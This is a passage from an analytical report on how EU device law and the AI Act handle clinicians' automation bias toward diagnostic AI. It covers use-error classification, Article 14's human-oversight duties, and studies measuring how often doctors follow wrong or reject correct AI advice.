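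If the manufacturer had no such study and assumed that radiologists would catch nine out of ten of the program's misses, its estimate would fall to about 0.17 patients per 1,000, a ninth of the figure based on the test. A manufacturer that writes such a catch rate into the file without evidence is guessing at the most influential number in the calculation, which can determine whether the risk looks acceptable.

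The doctors also missed most of these cancers without the program, so a manufacturer could reasonably conclude that the benefit outweighs the residual risk. It would still have to reduce that risk as far as possible.

### Design, warnings and training compared

For this entry, a design control could hide the program's boxes until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. A warning could appear beside every unmarked image, stating that the absence of a box does not rule out cancer. Training could have radiologists practise on images in which the program missed a tumour.

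Annex I does not explain its order of priority, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. Hiding the boxes affects every reading, including one by a temporary doctor who has never opened the instructions. A warning helps only if the radiologist notices it, and a message that appears on hundreds of images a week is easy to ignore. Training reaches only the people who attend, and they may forget it. Automation bias is a failure to check, so a control that relies on the user remembering to check can fail the same way.

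To make warnings more dependable, IEC 62366-1 requires the manufacturer to establish that the intended users can perceive and understand a warning in the setting where they use the device, and that the warning supports correct use. A warning given in a sentence on page 40 of the manual would probably not meet this requirement.

The order does not guarantee that any particular design control works. In the Japanese test, every doctor read the image before seeing the boxes, but they still overlooked most of the cancers that the program missed. A more sensitive program would address those failures directly. But if the manufacturer increased sensitivity by lowering the threshold for drawing a box, the program would cause more false alarms and needless scans, which ISO 14971 would require the manufacturer to assess as new risks. The test is a poor guide to clinics where the boxes appear immediately,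 because doctors there may defer to the program more often.

Some design controls also depend on the user's effort. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which discusses AI for examining bone marrow samples, proposes showing confidence levels, making it easy to disagree, and requiring clinicians to document their confirmation before a recommendation enters the medical record. These proposals are untested. A busy pathologist could confirm every case with the same click, just as a radiologist could enter a token first reading to reveal the boxes.

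Protective measures, the second rank, have limited use here because the program could not sound an alarm for a nodule it had failed to detect. It could, however, reject a blurred image and notify the user, so that nobody mistakes an unanalysed image for one with no findings.

The order of priority also limits how much a manufacturer can rely on the clinician. An instruction that "the radiologist must verify all results" is safety information, which ranks lowest. The check ranks higher only if the software enforces it. A manufacturer that could improve the detection model or the interface should not rely on the instruction instead.

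### Whether accepting a wrong output is a use error

Suppose the radiologist followed the instructions exactly. They read the X-ray, overlooked the nodule, consulted the program, saw no box and signed a normal report. IEC 62366-1 defines a use error as an action or lack of action that leads to "a different result than that intended by the manufacturer" or than the user expected. Under this definition, one could argue either way about whether missing the nodule was a use error.

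On the broad reading, this is a use error, because the manufacturer intended the radiologist and the program to find the cancer between them and they did not. Use errors include omissions and errors that the user never notices. They can also occur when the user follows the instructions, since the standard defines normal use as operation according to the instructions and states that use errors can occur within it. The term does not imply that the user is to blame. The standard explains that a use error can result from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings.

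On the narrow reading, the fault lies with the software. The standard does not count a malfunction that causes an unexpected result as a use error, and it excludes device failures from its harmful-use scenarios unless a use error caused them. Under a note on correct use, a departure from the instructions is a use error only if it changes the device's response. Accepting a blank screen changes nothing in the device, so the radiologist used the program correctly and then made a wrong clinical judgment.

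The answer depends largely on whether a missed nodule is a malfunction. A program that the manufacturer knows to detect 66% of cancers is working to specification when it misses one, so the exclusion for malfunctions probably does not apply. This supports the broad reading, particularly for the radiologist in the Japanese test who withdrew a correct finding after seeing no box. The case for it is weaker when a doctor would have missed the cancer anyway, since the program did not change the outcome.

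The narrow reading is harder to support under the FDA's definition, reproduced in ACRP's *Device Use Error*, which excludes only results "caused solely by device failure". If the program misses a nodule and the radiologist then fails to act, the device is not the sole cause.

A radiologist who knowingly skips the first reading to save time is consciously disregarding safety information, which IEC 62366-1 treats as abnormal use and its process does not assess. ISO 14971 still covers such conduct if it is foreseeable. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, says that ISO 14971 includes misuse arising from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether deliberate or not, and suggests that a single known occurrence is enough to make misuse foreseeable. Skipping a step under work pressure is surely predictable. Automation bias, by contrast, is usually not a conscious decision,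 so a manufacturer cannot make it abnormal use by warning against it.

Annex I requires the manufacturer to control the risk whichever label applies, because the annex covers all known and foreseeable hazards. But the label affects what evidence the manufacturer collects. If accepting a wrong output is a use error, the scenario enters the usability file and may lead to a test with real users. If it is only a software error, the manufacturer can record the program's detection rate without ever observing a radiologist. A manufacturer can avoid the dispute over labels by treating the missed nodule as a software fault and the radiologist's acceptance of it as a separate use scenario, with its own controls and test.

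## What the EU AI Act adds on human oversight

Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a manufacturer must control the risk that clinicians accept wrong output, but only as part of its general duties on hazards and use errors. Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a separate design requirement and mentions automation bias by name. The requirement will apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless a reform of the MDR removes them from its scope before then.

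### What manufacturers must design for

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Paragraph 1 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The requirement therefore covers how the software presents its results. A chest X-ray program that marked findings with boxes too faint to see on a hospital monitor would probably fail it, even if the underlying model were excellent.

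The "period of use" could mean the minutes a radiologist spends on one image or the years a hospital runs the program. On the second reading, a monthly audit of reports would count as oversight, but an audit alone would hardly be enough, because under paragraph 4 the overseer should be able to override an output in any particular situation.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. A manufacturer should therefore not use oversight to make up for a model it could have made more accurate. The aim also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as skipping the first reading to save time.

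Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The manufacturer can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as hiding the boxes until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. Instead or as well, it can identify measures for the deployer (here, the hospital) to carry out, such as having a second radiologist reread a sample of normal reports. In both cases the manufacturer must identify the measure before selling the product, so it cannot leave the hospital to work out suitable oversight for itself.

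Paragraph 3 does not rank the two kinds of measure. A manufacturer could argue that it meets Article 14 with hospital procedures alone, even if a change to the screen would work better. But both laws will apply to the same device, and the MDR would not allow the manufacturer to rely on procedures alone in that case, because it puts safe design ahead of warnings and training.

### The five abilities of the overseer

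Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The manufacturer has to supply the system in a form that makes each of these possible.

| Point | Ability | Example with the chest X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Knowing that the program misses about a third of cancers, and noticing if it stops marking anything after an update |
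| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output | Remembering that an image without boxes may still show a cancer |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a box marks an area to look at and is not a diagnosis |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reporting a nodule that has no box |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Switching the program off and reading without it |

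For most decision support, points (d) and (e) add little. A radiologist who signs the report can already ignore the program. Points (a) to (c) matter more because they concern what the radiologist knows.

The five abilities do not include recognising that a particular output is wrong. Point (a) comes closest, but it refers to anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, and a miss within the program's known error rate is none of these. A manufacturer could provide all five and still sell a product whose misses doctors mostly overlook, as they did in the Japanese test. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 is the best legal basis for demanding more.

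Point (b) is also difficult to apply to errors of omission, because it concerns reliance on "the output produced". An X-ray returned without boxes is still an output, but when a sepsis alert does not fire, nothing appears on the screen, and a manufacturer might argue that the nurse had no output to over-rely on. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat the aim in paragraph 2, but clearer wording would have prevented the dispute.

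Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, subject to exceptions for policing and border control. The Act prescribes no similar check for clinical AI and leaves the choice of check to the manufacturer.

### What the instructions must tell the hospital

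Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also lists what the instructions for use must contain. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the instructions must describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret the output.

Several other items on the list affect the clinician's check:

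- the accuracy that the deployer can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may change it
- known or foreseeable circumstances of use, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients
- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs, which are its automatic records of events

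The list includes accuracy figures for the system but has no entry for how well clinicians catch its errors. The item on circumstances of use could cover some of this. If a manufacturer's own tests showed that doctors withdrew correct findings when the program marked nothing, the manufacturer would know of a circumstance that creates a risk to health, and it would be hard to justify leaving that out of the instructions. A manufacturer that never ran such a test would have less to disclose, but it would still have to describe risks it could foresee.

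### Oversight as a risk control, and when overriding is dangerous

Questions 17 to 19 of the MDCG's 2025 FAQ explain how oversight under the AI Act fits with the MDR. The AI Board, which brings together member-state representatives under the Act, also endorsed the FAQ, but the FAQ is not binding.

In Question 17, on usability engineering, the MDCG repeats the MDR's duty to reduce use errors, recommends designing AI around its users and expects manufacturers to document this work for both laws. A manufacturer can therefore probably use its existing usability file as part of its evidence for Article 14.

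In its answer to question 18, the MDCG says that a system people can oversee has built-in limits it cannot override and responds to the human operator. The MDCG also expects the design to allow human intervention in critical decisions.

In its answer to question 19, the MDCG gives advice on treating oversight as a risk control and warns against letting a surgeon take over from a highly autonomous device at a critical moment.

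Article 14's qualifications resolve most of its apparent conflict with the warning. The article refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation" and to a stop button, but the overseer needs each ability only as far as it is appropriate and proportionate, and a stop must bring the system to a safe state. If a robot is halfway through closing a blood vessel, halting at once is not safe. The robot could instead be designed to finish the closure, hold its position and then hand over to the surgeon.

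The MDCG does not say so explicitly, but while the surgeon is blocked from intervening, the manufacturer cannot count the surgeon as a control in the risk file. The manufacturer would need to show by other means, such as technical tests and backup systems, that the device is safe enough on its own during those seconds. It would also have to define the critical phase narrowly, since a broad definition would remove the surgeon from much of the operation.

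### A duty of awareness without a test

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine point (b) in detail. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The legislative history barely explains why it does so. The European Parliament at one stage referred to experiments on over-trust in AI and called for safety by design and training to overcome automation bias, but the final recitals omit this passage.

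Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the Act requires manufacturers to enable awareness of automation bias but does not directly require them to reduce it. A manufacturer could treat this as a duty to notify, and add a paragraph about the bias to the manual. Some of the most useful measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, they argue, authorities should ask whether the manufacturer's measures work.

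The Act sets no threshold for this and prescribes no countermeasure. However, the MDCG reads the Act as requiring manufacturers to validate human oversight, along with accuracy and robustness, and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. A notified body could therefore ask the maker of the X-ray program what share of wrong outputs it expects radiologists to reject and how it tested this. But the manufacturer chooses the metric and could choose one that measures only the software.

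Proving a breach would also be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-creating the decision as an experiment would usually cost too much, so courts would depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the information the overseer received or the time stamps of decisions. For example, if a radiologist signed a report of normal findings two seconds after opening the image, they probably did not look at it properly.

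Another of their objections is weaker in medicine. Calling a decision biased requires knowing what the right decision was, and in their example of choosing job candidates, people can disagree about what is fair. With a suspected cancer, a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the patient has it. Hospitals may never learn of the patients they wrongly sent home, but a manufacturer can build a test from cases with a known diagnosis, as Ueda and colleagues did.

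*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions relying on individual overseers at all, because people tend to take shortcuts. It favours Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight, in which an institution must justify and evaluate an AI system before a democratic body reviews and approves it. Medical devices already go through part of this process, because most manufacturers need a notified body to examine their evidence. But that examination is of limited use if the evidence does not cover the clinician's behaviour.

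### Who answers for a bias that the design causes

Suppose the X-ray program displays a large green "no findings" banner on every unmarked image, and radiologists in an overworked department stop looking closely at those images. Article 14 does not settle how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer, which chose the banner, and the hospital, which set the workload.

Laux and Ruschemeier describe a mismatch between the law and the causes of automation bias. Article 14 places the duty of awareness on the manufacturer, which controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias appears in the hospital, which controls workload, training and the working environment. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that each party must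 deal with the causes it controls, but the Act does not state this.

The manufacturer's position in this example is weaker than Article 14 alone suggests. A misleading banner is an ergonomic feature, so the MDR's duty to reduce use errors applies to it. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people. A warning in the manual would be a weak response to either duty. The hospital has no equivalent duty under the MDR, so its share of the responsibility is less certain than the manufacturer's.

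The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) further complicates the hospital's position by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated score, even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated even when everyone has complied with the AI Act's oversight rules. They do not apply this to hospitals, but a department where doctors routinely signed whatever the software produced could face the same argument.

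### Reasons to leave the wording open

Some reasons for the vague wording are good. The AI Act covers recruitment and border control as well as medicine, and a countermeasure that suits a radiologist may be useless to a border guard. Research on automation bias in people who work with AI is still developing. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves warn that prescribing measures in advance for every use would miss important differences in context.

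A strict rule could also lead clinicians to rely on AI too little. If manufacturers were held responsible only for over-reliance, they would have an incentive to make their products express doubt too often, and clinicians might dismiss correct advice even more often than they did in the Japanese test.

A legal minimum for the share of errors that clinicians catch could also penalise a manufacturer for making its product safer. If an X-ray program were improved so that it missed only the faintest tumours, doctors would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining misses. The product would then score worse against the minimum even though fewer patients were harmed. A minimum for the doctor and program together would avoid this problem, but the result would still depend on how difficult the test images were.

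These are arguments against writing one number into a law for all sectors, but manufacturers should still measure how clinicians respond to their own products. Laux and Ruschemeier propose a middle course in which harmonised standards would refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards could include a checklist of known causes of automation bias and remedies for it, and manufacturers would have to keep up with new findings. They think testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard, but expect little support for requiring it everywhere because of the cost.

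Open wording also makes official guidance more important, but there is little of it so far. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, are not binding but help manufacturers decide whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements that high-risk systems must meet. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the target for adopting the final classification guidelines is the end of 2026.

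Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guideline specifically on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. It follows the June 2024 version of the Act, but Article 14 has not changed since. Manufacturers can use the guideline to plan, although authorities in other member states do not have to accept AESIA's interpretation.

### Which law should govern AI devices

EU institutions also debated whether Article 14 should apply to medical devices at all. The AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections of its Annex I. Products under Section A, which includes the MDR, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and they don't include Article 14 or the hospital's duties in Article 26. The EU would instead have to write any oversight requirements into the product law itself.

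The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 kept devices in Section A of Annex I and delayed the high-risk duties, but on 16 December the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR that would move devices to Section B. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the Parliament's research service, explains that the reform responded to unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays under the present device rules. The proposal's full title includes the change to Annex I, as an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee (2026) shows.

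The Parliament wanted to make the move sooner, through the Omnibus. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* describes the amendments that the Parliament adopted on 26 March 2026, one of which shifted the Section A laws to Section B. The member states in the Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements. Negotiations failed on 28 April, but the two sides reached a deal on 7 May.

The Council's view prevailed for devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) notes that industrial AI received an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It delayed the high-risk duties for devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and those for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage, from 2 August 2026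 to 2 December 2027. It also softened employers' duty to ensure their staff understand AI.

MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, had campaigned for a single route through the MDR. It argues that the device rules are already rigorous and that a second set of obligations adds paperwork and slows patients' access to new technology without making products safer. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, written before the deal, maintained that the Parliament's position would not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for devices.

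Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, agrees that developers must meet the same requirements under either section. Under Section A the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and under Section B the EU would have transferred them into the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. Either way, a manufacturer would go through one combined assessment.

Team-NB is more concerned about time. Notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can assess AI devices, and the procedure cannot start until the EU and its member states have passed implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB thinks both are unlikely to happen in time and predicts that implementation will fail unless policy changes. Its members would have to do this work, so they have an interest in a simpler route,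 but they also know better than most how long designation takes.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written by three academics during the Parliament's deliberations, defends the AI Act's direct application. They argue that safeguards moved into the MDR would depend on later legislation and standards, with no guarantee of their timing or scope. In their view, device law does not fully address risks such as biased training data or unequal results between patient groups. They also expect the move to add complexity, because each sector would develop its own version of the AI rules.

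The academics' strongest point concerns hospitals, because the MDR deals mainly with manufacturers, whereas the AI Act also gives duties to deployers. Team-NB may be right that developers would face the same requirements in either section, but in Section B hospitals would no longer have the AI Act's duty to assign trained and competent people to oversee the system. The academics' argument that patients need the safeguards now is somewhat weaker, since the May agreement postponed them to 2028 anyway.

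A compromise in the amended Act could also reduce Article 14's role even if devices stay in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a product law gives equivalent or better protection. Any limit must not lower the overall level of protection. These ranges include Articles 13 and 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

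Equivalence will be hard to judge for human oversight. The MDR is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because it ranks design above warnings. But it does not expressly require that users be able to override a system or remain aware of automation bias. If the Commission treated the MDR's general duties on use error as equivalent, manufacturers would again have to recognise for themselves that automation bias is a hazard.

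### The MDR reform in December 2026

The MDR reform has reopened the question that the May agreement seemed to settle. MedTech Europe has said it will use the reform to continue its campaign.

Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote on the reform in December. The Council adopted its position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, responded that this position would lower safety requirements for AI. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) had already warned in September against using the reform to take devices out of the AI Act.

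The Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text. If they move devices to Section B before August 2028, Article 14 will never have applied directly to devices that are high-risk because of their MDR class. Its requirements would then apply to those devices only to the extent that the EU wrote them into the MDR. Manufacturers designing products now cannot know which rules will apply.

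## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

EU law leaves manufacturers to judge how often clinicians will catch a device's mistakes, and experiments have found very different rates. In the Japanese X-ray test, doctors found about one in ten of the cancers the program missed. In a study of knee scans, clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong.

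Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. Some count every wrong decision that follows a wrong output, including cases the doctor would have got wrong anyway. Others count only the correct judgements that doctors give up after seeing a wrong output, which measures over-reliance more closely.

### Knee scans read with and without AI

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The AI was wrong on about 9% of the scans, and these were its own errors rather than ones the researchers had planted.

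With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it. Wang and colleagues attribute these mistakes to automation bias.

The 45.5% figure is a share of the mistakes that remained, not the rate at which clinicians follow wrong advice. It would go up if the clinicians made fewer mistakes of other kinds. The study's breakdown of results gives a more useful rate. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the clinician gave a wrong diagnosis in about 24% of the assisted readings.

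Even the 24% figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because clinicians sometimes change their minds about a difficult scan for no particular reason, and some of the switches from right to wrong were probably chance. When the AI and the unaided clinician were both wrong, the clinician switched to the right answer, against the AI's advice, in almost four out of ten assisted readings.

The clinicians did not notice the AI's effect on them. When the researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that it had misled them. Average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds per scan, which could mean that they checked less, or only that the AI helped them settle easy cases faster.

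### Wrong answers from language models

More recent trials use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which give a diagnosis in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

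Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered altered ones. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. If the altered advice lowered accuracy only in the three cases where it appeared, first-choice accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

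The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered, then saw a language model's answer with cited sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

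In 48 decisions, the physicians' initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. The physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these (35%). Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians relied on the model selectively, since with blind deference they would have changed their answer nearly every time. That is fair, but a third is still a high rate for doctors who had already committed to the right answer.

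### Experience as protection

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues reported that wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms at every level of experience, although the most experienced were misled less often. Later studies have mostly found the same. In the knee study, the AI misled specialists in sports medicine in an average of 1.6 readings each, their trainees in 3.1, and other orthopaedic doctors in 4.5. The other orthopaedic doctors had five to ten years of practice, so experience of the particular task seems to be what protects doctors.

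The doctors who were easiest to mislead also benefited most from the AI. It corrected about 36 readings for each non-specialist and about four for each specialist. A hospital that kept the tool away from inexperienced staff would avoid some over-reliance but make many more mistakes.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions each, with AI predictions that were wrong for two or three of them. The wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but medical students deferred to the AI more. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Zewe reports in an MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians "caught AI errors".

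The experiment shows that wrong advice did little measurable harm on a very hard task, but it is weak evidence that these physicians could recognise the AI's errors. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of the photographs. At that rate, only about one physician in three or four would have had a correct answer to lose on the photographs the AI got wrong. Accuracy also doesn't capture over-reliance when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI.

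### Correct advice that doctors reject

Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped them. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, calls this algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the topic find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

Under-reliance varies as much as over-reliance. In the knee study, clinicians who had been wrong alone took the AI's correct diagnosis about 97% of the time. The dermatology physicians did so in 110 of 171 decisions. In the other 61, they kept their wrong answer or switched to another wrong one. They were about as likely to refuse good advice as to accept bad advice. But the model was right far more often than wrong, so they missed 61 correct answers by refusing good advice and lost 17 by accepting bad advice.

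Counts from the two studies can also be used to compare the AI alone with the AI checked by a doctor. The figures for the AI alone and in the last two rows are derived from the published results.

| | Knee scans, Wang and colleagues | Skin questions, Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 87.2% correct | 70.8% correct |
| AI alone | 90.9% correct | 87.5% correct |
| Doctors with AI | 96.4% correct | 82.6% correct |
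| Wrong AI outputs where the doctor ended up right | about 67% | about 34% |
| Correct AI outputs where the doctor ended up wrong | under 1% | about 10% |

The knee clinicians did better than the AI alone because they corrected most of its errors and almost never changed a correct output to a wrong one. The dermatology physicians did worse than the AI alone, because they were right in 31 decisions where it was wrong but wrong in 67 where it was right.

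### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

A reviewer raises accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time and its reviewer corrects half of its errors, or 2.5 per 100 cases. Accuracy still falls if the reviewer also overrules more than about one in 38 of the correct outputs. As a system improves, it leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to overrule by mistake, so a reviewer of the same skill can go from raising accuracy to lowering it.

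Medical Economics and epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, both describe a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. It found that combining the two improved results when the people were better than the AI, but that adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. According to Medical Economics, however, the combination of clinician and AI did not beat the AI alone.

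*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with language models that point the same way:

- In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.
- In their 2025 trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.
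- In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. They again did not outperform the AI alone.

*AI as teammate in medical diagnosis* (2025) reports results from what appears to be the Everett trial. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first, while the AI alone scored 87%. The differences between the last three figures were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that physicians using the AI did better or worse than the AI alone.

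Language models still help doctors on average, though not by much. In a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, Feuerriegel and co-authors found that physicians using a model were 0.20 standard deviations more accurate in their diagnoses than physicians working without one. So a manufacturer can truthfully advertise that doctors do better with its product even if the doctor doesn't make the product safer. To show that the doctor does, the manufacturer would need to compare doctors using the product with the AI alone.

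These results are not a good reason to remove the clinician. A written case already contains the relevant history and test results, but in a clinic someone has to gather them. Radiology may also be different, since epocrates reports that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

A reviewer can also make patients safer while lowering accuracy. One who prevents a fatal mistake and orders three needless scans lowers the accuracy score but probably helps the patients. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that their experiment with radiologists did not assess the harm that wrong decisions could cause. In that experiment too, the language model alone outperformed every group of doctors.

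### Planted errors and missing patients

In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would accept in a product. Trials with many planted errors could understate automation bias in daily use, because seeing several errors in an hour may make a doctor suspicious. A doctor who sees an error only every few weeks may stop checking for them.

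These studies could also overstate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. Accepting a wrong diagnosis in a study harms nobody, and participants may put in less effort than they would for a real patient. Many also lack information that would expose the error. Xu and colleagues gave physicians a photograph without the patient's age or history, and the physicians could not examine the skin or ask how long the rash had been there.

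*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial that left the AI's errors at their natural frequency. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Twelve readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, which is 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong and about two in every 1,000 readings overall.

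Twelve events are too few for a precise estimate, which is the main reason researchers plant errors. But planted errors may differ from the ones a product really makes. Researchers decide how plausible a wrong diagnosis looks when they insert it, and that decision partly determines how many doctors will accept it.

The experiments are also short, with six to 200 cases per person, so they provide little evidence of how a radiologist who has used the same program every day for two years responds to wrong advice.

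### Explanations

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues used a deliberately biased imaging model to test whether explanations help clinicians notice an AI's faulty reasoning. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine when it came with explanations, so the explanations restored only a small part of the lost accuracy. With a normal model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by over four points.

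Those explanations were visual, but language models can give reasons in words. Spitzer and colleagues tested whether that works better. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 real cases with scans. One group had no AI advice. The other three saw GPT-4's advice, with its errors left in, as a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

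Step-by-step reasoning gave the best accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above the group working alone and 7.2 above the short answer. But it was not clearly better at helping radiologists reject errors:

| Format of the advice | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists' answers matched |
|---|---|
| Short answer | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

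The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the advice was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. It did so in comparison with the list, but wrong diagnoses were about as persuasive with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer. Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage persisted after adjustment for this difference, but it was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

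The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a single answer as riskier than a list, but in this experiment radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it headed a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that is not on it. The result makes the FDA's old reasoning look doubtful as a general rule, but one experiment does not refute it, particularly as GPT-4 was wrong about more of the cases when it produced a list.

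Citations have a similar weakness. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when the model was wrong, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions if they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they thought none did. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations, and physicians who already found the answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. Still, a link to a source gives little protection if physicians misjudge what the source supports.

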